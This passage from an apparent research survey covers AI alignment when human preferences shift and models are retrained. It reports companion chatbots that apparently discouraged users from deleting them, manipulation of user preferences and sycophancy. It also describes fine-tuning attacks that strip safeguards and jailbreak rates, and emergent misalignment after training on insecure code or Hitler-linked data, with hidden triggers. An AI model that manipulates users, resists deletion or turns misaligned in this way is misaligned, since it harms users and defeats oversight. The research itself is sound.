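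The formal model also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose Bob dislikes exercise, and a system keeps pushing him to run until he loves it. If the scores are the same as before, the mathematics is identical, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the problem sometimes doesn't determine the right objective, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about the influence.

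### Changed minds and noisy answers

People's answers also change when no AI system is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of three to five sessions within about two weeks. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

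Six of the cases came up twice in every session. People changed their answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs, and when they were likely to find it difficult, judging by a model fitted to their answers on the unrepeated cases.

People can change their answers without changing their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which describes choices as partly random, a person who consistently scores one patient 2 points higher than another will still choose the other patient about 12% of the time. Leads of about 1.4 to 2.8 points produce the whole range, from 20% down to 6%. The formula also predicts more changes in harder cases, where the lead is smaller. An assistant that always predicted a person's usual answer could therefore be wrong 6% to 20% of the time on such cases, even if neither the person nor the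 assistant had drifted.

Keswani and colleagues also found some evidence of real change. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, and some participants changed much more than others. They also split participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated cases and on how well their session models agreed. The 153 people who were less stable on both measures were harder to predict than the 147 who were more stable on both. The difference in error rate was 16 percentage points for a model trained on each person's own answers, and 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's.

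That difference partly results from how the groups were defined, since the erratic answers that put people in the unstable group also make them hard to predict. Models of the unstable participants also got worse over time, which is more telling. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors increased significantly for three of the four training sessions.

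Even a real change can be hard to interpret. The more stable participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients, which may mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. If they were tired, an AI system should probably use their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered, it should use the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices, so doctors who allocate real kidneys might have more stable preferences. Changes over years might be larger than those in the study.

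### Making influence part of alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose that if developers can't avoid influencing people, they could try to control how. They describe preferences as having layers: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and more abstract values. A household may want salmon tonight, aim to save £500 by summer, think of itself as frugal and care about security. An assistant that serves only the immediate wants may gradually undermine the other layers.

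Kanwal and Tran also argue that people form preferences partly while expressing them. In experiments by Kahneman and Tversky, people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. So a developer who asks what users want may influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran therefore object to comparing every policy with inaction, because inaction always passes that test and a system that must pass it may rarely do anything useful. They want developers to treat a person's preferences and beliefs as part of the system they are controlling, and to limit how an assistant may change them.

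A relationship with an AI system could make such influence stronger. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) consider people who come to see an assistant as a friend or companion. They expect this to become more common as assistants remember more about their users and do more for them. *Socioaffective alignment* means aligning a system with people's goals while accounting for how the system and its user shape each other socially and emotionally. Kirk and colleagues point out that such a relationship can both change what people want, which is the target in terms of feedback control, and bias how they judge the system's behaviour, which is the sensor.

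Kirk and colleagues call it *social reward hacking* when an AI system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions in ways that raise the system's short-term reward but harm the person's long-term well-being. For example, a companion app might keep conversations going by making its user feel guilty about leaving. They cite reports that chatbots on the companion app Replika dissuaded users from deleting it. Training can reinforce such an effect even if neither the developer nor the system intends it.

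Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts that can arise within one person. Present comfort may conflict with future well-being, advice may help somebody decide while making the decision less their own, and an undemanding companion may ease loneliness while making human company seem harder. These conflicts are plausible, but most research on how people respond to computers came from single sessions, so there was little direct evidence of how the conflicts develop over years. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for studies of real relationships.

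*The Specification Trap*, a philosophical paper from 2025, argues more broadly that any fixed description of human values will eventually fit badly, partly because advanced AI will create situations that the description doesn't cover. This is a good reason to expect such a description to need revision, but people might be able to revise it as those situations arise, as they do with laws.

In her 2023 essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann warns that AI systems might change people's values illegitimately, or might prevent legitimate changes that would otherwise have happened. She ties legitimacy to self-determination, or how much say people have in how their own values develop. By this standard, it is not enough to satisfy Bob's later preferences, because the system decides what he will become, or to protect his earlier ones, because that may stop him from changing.

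### A simulation of assistants that hold people back

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, to study the risk of preventing change. A list of 60 numbers represents each person's values. Another list represents the values that would work best in current social conditions, and it drifts over time and sometimes jumps.

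At each step, a person's values change slightly at random and move towards those of their neighbours. They also move a share *w* of the way towards what works best, and a share α of the way towards the assistant's record of the person's values. The record is a running average that moves a share λ of the way towards the person's current values at each step, so the assistant always pulls people towards values they held earlier.

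Tomašev and colleagues call α, which measures how strongly the assistant influences its user, "alignment strength". They acknowledge that this isn't a standard use of the term. In the model, the assistant carries out tasks faithfully according to its record at every value of α, including 0.

In the simulations, people with higher α adapted more slowly and did worse. A simplified version, with one person, no neighbours and conditions that change at a steady rate, shows why. The person ends up (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps behind the conditions, and the assistant's record ends up another 1/λ steps behind the person. With *w* = 0.05, the simulation's default, the lags are as follows.

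| α | λ | Steps the person is behind current conditions | Steps the record is behind the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 2 |

The gap between person and assistant is the same in the first three rows, although the person in the third row is six times as far behind as the one in the first. As with the two households, measuring the gap doesn't reveal how much the assistant influences the person. The last row shows that a strongly influential assistant does much less harm if it updates its record quickly.

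A sudden change can have a more lasting effect. When Tomašev and colleagues shifted the best values by a large amount, people with α = 0.1 recovered fairly quickly, while those with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted. The second group also kept using their assistants, because people in the model stop using an assistant only when its values differ from *their own*. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the difference between the assistant's values and the person's. At the model's default settings, a person whose assistant is 0.5 units away from their values uses it 29% of the time. If sycophancy hides 80% of the effect of that difference, they use it 78% of the time.

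Society as a whole can also change more slowly if institutions adapt to what people currently value. If institutions adapt as fast as people adapt to social conditions, and λ = 0.1, the speed at which those conditions change falls to one-half of what outside forces would otherwise produce when α = 0, and to one-seventh when α = 0.5.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The assistant can only pull people backwards and never helps them learn, so any influence it has must slow them down. It also pulls just as hard on people who have mostly stopped using it. Everyone in the model has an assistant, and the model contains no data from real users. The simulation shows what a backward-looking assistant could do to people who would otherwise adapt well, but not how common such assistants are.

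It also assumes that there is a best set of values for current conditions and that people will move towards it unless something holds them back. But the values that bring somebody success in a society may be unjust, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty. This matters for their proposed remedy, because an assistant must know which values its user ought to have in order to weaken its influence as the user falls further behind. Updating the record faster requires only current information about the user, but a record updated fast enough would also pick up the kind of noise found in the kidney study.

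### Whether a moving target excuses drift

If people's new preferences can replace their old ones as the target, a system can make any drift count as alignment by changing what people want to match what it does. The developers of the assistant whose menus rise by £1 a round could say at every stage that users' preferences had nearly caught up with the menus. A definition of alignment that allows for changing preferences therefore needs a way to tell which changes count.

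Two cases can help test the proposed criteria. In the first, an assistant leads a household to want £80 menus by never showing it anything cheaper. In the second, a household asks an assistant about farming, gets accurate answers and decides to give up meat. A good criterion should reject the first change and accept the second.

*Constructive Alignment* contains several candidate criteria. One is *reflective endorsement*, which is met if a person looks back with their final preferences and approves of what happened. The second household passes, but the first may too, since it now likes its dinners. Bob also passes. This criterion uses the changed preferences to judge the process that changed them, which is what the objection is about. Using each household's earlier preferences instead would rule out the first change, but it could also rule out the second if that household had been fond of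 beef.

*Bounded influence* is harder to evade. It limits how far people's preferences may move from where they would have been under some comparison policy. If the first household would otherwise have stayed at £60, and its wishes move towards £80 by 10% of the gap each round, the change would exceed a £5 limit in the third round. But giving up meat is also a large change, so the same kind of limit might block it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the setting, and suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. Much of what counts as legitimate therefore depends on which comparison and limit are chosen.

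Their formula also misses some kinds of influence because it compares the *expected* preferences under the two policies. A system that was equally likely to push somebody £20 up or £20 down would appear to have no influence. Comparing the full range of outcomes would fix this. A society in which nearly everybody uses similar assistants is a harder problem, because there may be nobody left to show how preferences would have developed without them.

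*Epistemic integrity* requires that an assistant not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. This allows accurate answers about farming, and would also allow the short AI dialogues, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, that reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20% for at least two months. A ban on all influence would rule out these dialogues. But the first assistant violates the requirement only if the household comes to believe something false, such as that a decent dinner can't cost less. If the household has simply acquired a taste for salmon, all the beliefs it relies on may be true.

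Another constraint, *inner coherence*, limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. It does little to prevent a thorough conversion, because someone who has changed completely may feel no conflict. It could even count against the second household, which might spend months torn between its love of beef and its new convictions.

The *empowerment* constraint is that people can still shape their own future. The first assistant does badly on it because its household may no longer know how to eat for £60. The second does well if it will still plan a beef stew for anyone who asks. But Kanwal and Tran give this constraint more weight when the system is uncertain about what a person wants. A system that has made its users predictable would have little uncertainty left, so the constraint would be weakest where the system had influenced them most successfully. Developers could avoid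 this by protecting people's options however confident the system is.

Ammann's emphasis on self-determination suggests looking at how the change came about. The first household never agreed to have its choices narrowed, while the second asked for information and could have ignored it. Developers could ask people in advance which kinds of influence they want and tell them later what influence has occurred. But people can't always know beforehand how a new experience will affect them, and their instructions may conflict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Respecting her choices could mean obeying either instruction.

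The objection is therefore strong against anyone who accepts people's current approval as sufficient evidence of alignment. It is much weaker against criteria that rely on something the system can't change just by gaining people's approval, such as records of what they wanted before, comparisons with people who used a different system, the accuracy of their beliefs, and whether they can still choose otherwise. None of these criteria reliably distinguishes the two households in every version of the example. But developers who kept records of earlier preferences would at least notice that one household's budget had risen by nearly £18 while its assistant stayed the same, and could ask the household whether it knew why.

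## Whether current training rewards recovery from drift

When a household notices its food bill rising and complains, it is correcting its assistant from outside. The assistant would need a tendency to return to the budget in order to do so unprompted. In a language model, that tendency would have to come mainly from training, which strengthens whatever behavior raises the score developers have chosen. The score therefore shows which kinds of recovery developers are training for, although a model can also pick up habits they did not intend.

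### What the usual objective scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the parameters θ that give the highest value of

*J*(θ) = average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β·KL(π_θ, π₀),

where the average runs over prompts *x* and the responses *y* that the present model gives to them. Both terms, the reward and the penalty for leaving the reference model π₀, depend only on how the model behaves with its present weights. If next month's retraining would ruin that behaviour, *J*(θ) is no lower.

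Two models that agree on the probability of every response therefore get the same score, even if the next update would affect them very differently. Take a toy model with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, whose weekly menus cost £60 × *w*₁*w*₂. Weights of 1 and 1 give menus of £60, and so do weights of 10 and 0.1, so the usual objective gives no reason to prefer either model. Suppose one step of later training pushes the cost up. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the product, which is the size of the other weight. With a step size of 0.01, the first model's weights both become 1.01, and its menus rise to £61.21. The second model's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its menus rise to £120.01.

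Objectives for repeated training can have the same gap. In their survey, Chen and colleagues define continual learning as training one model to minimize its total loss on a series of tasks. This objective covers more tasks, but it still evaluates a single set of weights, so it doesn't measure what another round of training would do.

An objective that took later updates into account could be

*J*(θ) + λ × average of *S*(*U*(θ)).

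Here *U* is an update drawn from those developers expect, *U*(θ) gives the weights after that update, *S* scores how well a model with those weights behaves, and λ sets how much that score counts. If *S* subtracts a point for every pound over £60, the first toy model loses 1.21 points and the second loses 60.01.

This is expensive because developers have to simulate updates throughout training. If each simulated update takes 64 steps, every step of the main training needs at least 64 more. Developers must also work out how a small change in the starting weights would change the result. For an update of one step, *U*(θ) = θ − α∇*L*(θ), where *L* is the loss that the update reduces, the gradient of the added score is

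(*I* − α*H*)∇*S*(*U*(θ)),

where *I* is the identity matrix and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *L*. For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* has 64 billion billion entries. Software can multiply *H* by a vector without writing it out, but that takes extra time and memory at each simulated step.

Developers can drop *H* by assuming that the update would shift the weights by the same amount from any starting point. In the toy example, this halves the pressure towards equal weights, so training would still move towards the more robust model.

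Bakman and colleagues used this shortcut to train a language model on the reverse of this kind of objective. One term rewarded the model for behaving well now, and the other rewarded it for behaving badly after a single step of training on unrelated, harmless data. Their success shows that training can shape how a model responds to a later update. But preparing a model for one known update is easier than protecting it from every update somebody might make.

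Developers would have to choose the simulated updates carefully even if simulation took no compute. A model that behaves the same way after every update can't be corrected, which is also the drawback of goal preservation. The simulated updates should therefore include some corrections, and *S* should reward the model for following them.

### Learning only from good conversations

A model can also go wrong within a conversation, while its weights stay the same. In supervised fine-tuning, it mostly learns from conversations in which the earlier replies were good, but in use the earlier replies are its own and may contain mistakes. If an assistant planning a week's meals spends half the budget on lobster for Monday, it has to plan the other six days with what is left. Example conversations by competent writers rarely show how to recover from such a mistake.

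Researchers studied this problem before today's assistants existed, in *imitation learning*, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose a task has *T* steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches. The learner's expected total loss is then at most *T*²ε above the expert's. This bound grows with the square of *T* because the learner has *T* chances to make a first mistake, and each one can lead to unfamiliar situations where it gets all the remaining steps wrong. If ε is 0.1%, the bound is 0.1 for a 10-step task and 10 for a 100-step task.

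Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a limit that can be much lower. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations that *the learner itself* reaches, and *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The learner's extra cost over *T* steps is then at most *uT*ε. In the proof, the expert starts by doing the whole task, and the learner takes it over one step at a time. Each of the *T* handovers adds at most *u*ε on average.

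If the expert can undo any mistake with a penalty of no more than 5, the limit for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.5. But if a mistake can't be undone, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the limit again grows with the square of the number of steps. The limit therefore grows linearly only if the learner does well in the situations it reaches itself and an expert could recover from its mistakes. The second condition fails if, for example, an assistant has emptied a bank account, however it was trained.

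To meet the first requirement, Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger. In each round, the learner attempts the task, the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on these answers and all earlier ones. They tried it on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to collect conversations in which it has already gone wrong and ask people to write the next reply.

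These results are upper limits, so they don't show that assistants trained on good conversations will compound their errors. A language model's pretraining data includes plenty of text in which people notice and correct mistakes, and the model may do the same in situations that its post-training never covered. Any compounding may also appear only in long conversations, just as the two assistants in the opening example differed little over the first few turns.

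Some evidence suggests that mistakes compound in language models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes on long tasks when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. Asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises related experiments with lookups and running sums. Larger models were affected too, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

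Reasoning helps less when it has already gone wrong. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four safer models continue from the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning about harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37% on average. When the other four models instead continued from the opening words of the safest model's reasoning, their share rose from 44% to 64%. The models tended to continue in whichever direction the text had started, safe or unsafe, so this tendency does not favour aligned behaviour.

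### What pulls a model back, and towards what

Current training probably rewards some recovery from drift. The penalty for moving away from the reference model applies throughout a training run, but not after it. If a bad batch of data pushes the policy away from the reference model without raising the reward, further training tends to bring it back. Within a run, the reward and penalty together have a definite optimum, the policy proportional to π₀e^(*r*/β), from which DPO is derived.

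However, that point depends on the reference model as well as the reward. Suppose the reference model gives a thrifty menu 30% of the time and an expensive one otherwise, and the reward favours thrift by one point. The policy settles at 54% thrifty menus with β = 1 and 76% with β = 0.5. If the household always wants thrift, the pull towards the reference model preserves some of the error. Like the retention term described earlier, though, it helps when the new data are bad.

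Reinforcement learning over several turns gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The model produces the earlier replies itself, so some conversations contain its errors. If the reward depends on how the conversation turns out, the model earns more by noticing an earlier error and compensating for it in later replies. Ross and colleagues wanted models to have this kind of exposure to their own errors, but with an expert in place of the reward.

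But this practice becomes rarer as the model improves. A model that slips on 1% of turns will slip in about 10% of ten-turn conversations, while one that slips on 0.1% of turns will slip in only about 1% of them. Training could therefore make slips rare without teaching the model much about recovering from them. As with the biased sensor earlier, the model also learns to return to whatever behaviour earns the most reward, even if that behaviour is flattery.

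Developers can give a model more practice at recovery by starting it off with flawed reasoning. Peng and colleagues found that models usually get a reward only for the final response, so they used a method called RECAP to make that response depend on recovery. They start the model's responses to some harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, and its responses to some harmless requests with reasoning that leads to a refusal. To earn the reward, the model has to abandon that reasoning and give an appropriate answer. RECAP trains the model only on the text it adds.

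In tests on two models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, RECAP raised scores more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, by an average of 12.3% for openly harmful requests, 21.0% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for helpfulness on requests that models often refuse needlessly. Performance in mathematics held up. Scores also improved when the models were not given a bad start, so the models had learned more than how to reject one kind of opening.

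RECAP takes the bad openings from other models, whose mistakes may differ from those of the model being trained. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own mistakes instead. A second model monitors the reasoning and marks where it first becomes unsafe. The software cuts the text there, stores it, and later restarts the model from that point. New examples replace old ones because the model's typical mistakes change as it learns. Zhang and colleagues report that this made three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters more robust, especially against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

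This training rewards recovery, but only towards what the automatic judge accepts. In Self-ReSET, the model gets 1 point for a safe answer to a harmful request or for a helpful, safe answer to a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. If the judge labels a frank medical answer unsafe, the model learns to correct frankness as if it were drift. The model also gets the same reward whether it drifted and recovered or never drifted. This matters little if the drift stays in private reasoning, but an agent that deletes files before it recovers has already done damage.

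The training objectives of RECAP and Self-ReSET also omit the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is an earlier model. They limit how far a single step can move the policy from its latest version, but many small steps can add up. Some current training therefore rewards recovery within an answer without penalising drift over the course of training.

### What happened to models' stances during post-training

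In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on how post-training changes what a model favours. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion, and tested them repeatedly during training. They use "value drift" to mean any shift in the values a model expresses, whether or not people want it.

They measured values through *stances*. They selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, from questions that people in 75 countries had put to language models. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and they averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the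 same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

From these averages they calculated two quantities:

- *Drift magnitude* is the probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its probability at the start. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is 0.15.
- *Drift time* is the share of the training steps that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means that it got there in the first 9% of training.

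Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. The smaller Llama model was trained on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

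Nobody built these data sets to give a model opinions about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. The model apparently learned much of its neutrality from an older chatbot's refusals.

They then applied three kinds of preference training: proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method of reinforcement learning from human feedback; DPO; and simple preference optimization (SimPO). Unlike the other two, SimPO has no reference model. It trains the model to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues report little or no drift from training on two widely used collections of human and AI preferences. Training on UltraFeedback, one of those collections, changed the probability of a neutral answer as follows.

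| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

All nine changes are in the same direction, and the largest is more than half the size of the change in neutrality from WildChat, so "little or no drift" understates the drift. Still, preference training didn't overturn the stances set earlier. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style.

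They tested that explanation by making 9,453 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting responses and others to prefer the opposing ones. The methods now gave clearly different results on immigration for the smaller Llama model.

PPO left the model's stance almost unchanged. Support changed by 0.00 when training favoured it and by −0.02 when training favoured opposition. Weakening the penalty for leaving the reference model allowed more drift, which suggests that the penalty had limited it. DPO raised support by 0.53 when training favoured it, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when training favoured that. SimPO raised support by 0.15 when training favoured it, with a drift time of 0.34, and changing its margin made little difference.

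DPO used a learning rate twenty times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of its larger effect may come from bigger steps rather than from the method itself. SimPO has no reference model, yet it moved the model less than DPO did, so a reference model can't be the only thing that slows drift.

The results support the idea that PPO's penalty limits change, but not that it restores alignment. The penalty preserved whatever stance supervised fine-tuning had produced, including neutrality copied from refusals. Bhatia and colleagues also didn't test recovery, which would have required shifting a model's stance and then removing the pressure to see whether the original stance returned.

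Supervised fine-tuning may matter as much in larger systems. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained two Gemini models using only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions. Each pair scored very similarly on measures including unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team warns that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. The similar scores also don't show that the models recover from drift equally well, because the alignment tests used single prompts.

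### Training for the next update

Researchers have tried to account for later updates in the training objective, mainly to stop people from removing a model's safeguards. The best-known early attempt for language models is *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it to answer dangerous questions, so Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B against simulated attacks. At each training step, they fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, scored the result, and used the gradient from the attacked weights to change the original ones. A second term in the objective preserved the model's general abilities.

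The training to prevent recovery of dangerous knowledge ran for 750 steps and used simulated fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each. Running one full attack per training step would take 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, although a shortcut allowed attacks to be sampled with less computation.

Rewarding the model for making the attacker's loss as large as possible taught it to disrupt only the start of an attack. The loss rose sharply in the first few steps but stayed low later on. Rewarding the model for being as uncertain as possible about the dangerous answers after the attack worked better. An objective scored after an update can therefore produce a defence that fails if the attacker continues a little longer.

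After a range of real attacks, most lasting 500 steps, the protected model answered 35% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 61% for the best competing method and 25% for random guessing. But the protection lowered scores on tests of harmless knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also weaker against some learning rates and against methods that train only a small number of parameters.

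The model's refusals were harder to protect than its lack of knowledge. After attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the protected model and 73% against the ordinary one, while the protected model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The refusal result is more relevant to second-order alignment, which usually requires a model to keep behaving well with knowledge it still has.

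*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on a high alignment score before an update. It divides the effect of fine-tuning on alignment into two forces. The *driving force* depends on how the new data relate to aligned and non-aligned responses. The *rebound force* depends on how aligned the model already is and how narrow its distribution of responses is. The paper uses the rebound force to explain how later fine-tuning can reverse earlier alignment, so the force needn't restore alignment, despite its name.

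Developers can also add protection during an update. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which becomes stronger when the training data or the model's behaviour look unsafe. Developers then don't have to predict every future update, but whoever fine-tunes the model has to use the method. The penalty again pulls the model towards an earlier one, so it preserves any faults that the risk measure misses.

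Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, repair a model after it has been fine-tuned. They note that a model hardened in advance can still become unsafe if it is fine-tuned on enough harmful data. Their method suits companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. It alternates between two steps. One simulates a little more fine-tuning on harmful and ordinary data, and the other trains a small set of additional weights to restore refusals without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. The company can then add these weights to any customer's version of the same model.

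For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, five rounds of fine-tuning on purely harmful data left between 2% and 18% of answers safe. The patch raised this to 100% in all six tests. When the data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, 94% to 100% of answers were safe with the patch, and accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 points of its level without the patch. The patch repairs the models very well, but they don't recover by themselves. The company applies the patch, which restores the refusals the company chose when training it.

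### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could train three versions of the same open model to the same score on ordinary tests. The first would use the usual objective, the second would use the same objective but also practise recovering from its own mistakes, and the third would add a term to the objective for behaviour after simulated updates. All three would need to use the same amount of computing, since extra training might help by itself. Each should also start from a reference model with a known fault, such as planning £80 menus for households that want to spend £60. Training would remove the fault, so researchers could later distinguish a return to the reference model's behaviour from a return to what people want.

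The researchers would then push each version off course in two ways. In conversation, they would make it continue from one of its own bad replies. Between conversations, they would fine-tune it, either on unrelated data or on examples of expensive menus. As in the earlier test of self-maintenance, the pushes should vary in size, and some should be of kinds not used in training any of the versions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of safety under fine-tuning and other tampering, could supply some of these pushes.

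After the push, every version would get the same neutral conversations or training data, with nobody correcting it. Unpushed copies would serve as controls and get the same material. Drift magnitude would measure how far each version had moved, and an adapted form of drift time could measure how long it took to return. About 200 trials per version would usually be enough to tell a 20% chance of returning from a 10% chance, but the researchers should repeat the training several times in case the result of one run was due to chance.

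They should also include households that really want to start spending £80, and train each version on those households' corrections. A version that then went back to £60 would be resisting a legitimate change.

If the version with the usual objective recovered from unfamiliar pushes as well as the other two, and followed the legitimate change, current training would already produce recovery that its objective doesn't reward. If only the version with practice recovered in conversation, and only the one with the added term recovered after fine-tuning, developers would have to train for each kind of recovery separately. If all three went back to £80 menus when the household still wanted £60, the pull towards the reference model would have persisted despite the training meant to remove that model's fault.

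## Whether alignment survives further training, and whether tests can show it in advance

Researchers have already run simpler experiments of this kind on existing models. They trained a well-behaved model further, then tested it again. In most cases they chose the new data because they expected it to damage the model's alignment, so the results are better evidence of what further training can do than of what it usually does.

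### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

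Their main test consisted of eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". They also trained two comparison models. One was trained on the same requests with secure answers, and the other on the same insecure code, but with users asking for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. So insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. What the code implied about the assistant that wrote it also seemed to matter.

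Owain Evans, who worked on the study, explained the result in an interview with Qureshi (2026) by saying that a chatbot simulates an assistant with a certain personality. An assistant that is kind and honest about everything except Python would be a very odd character, and pre-training text contains few like it. A generally malicious character is much more familiar, so training arrives at it more easily. Evans said this isn't a full explanation, because neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours. But when OpenAI repeated the study, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

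If the explanation is right, checking training examples one at a time won't catch every problem. In another experiment, Evans and his colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that were each harmless, such as the name of a favourite composer, but together matched Hitler's biography. When a later question used the same format, the model often gave its name as Hitler and expressed his politics.

An update can therefore damage behaviour that its training data don't cover. For example, if a company retrains the household's assistant on sales conversations in which the seller quietly overcharges, the assistant's advice about medicines might also change.

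### Repairs that leave part of the fault

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment. All three worked well on the usual questions, but the models still misbehaved when a question resembled the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*.

The first remedy is to mix the bad data with good data. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. A tester who didn't know that the poisonous recipes were all for fish or seafood would have had little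 reason to try these questions.

They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and then asked the eight questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the training data | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Misaligned answers, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
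| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Someone who relied on the ordinary questions would have concluded that even a mixture with 90% insecure code was nearly harmless.

The second remedy is to train the model on good data afterwards, which is what a developer would probably do after discovering the fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers became very rare on the ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The tenfold difference is uncertain because 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions from each of three trained models).

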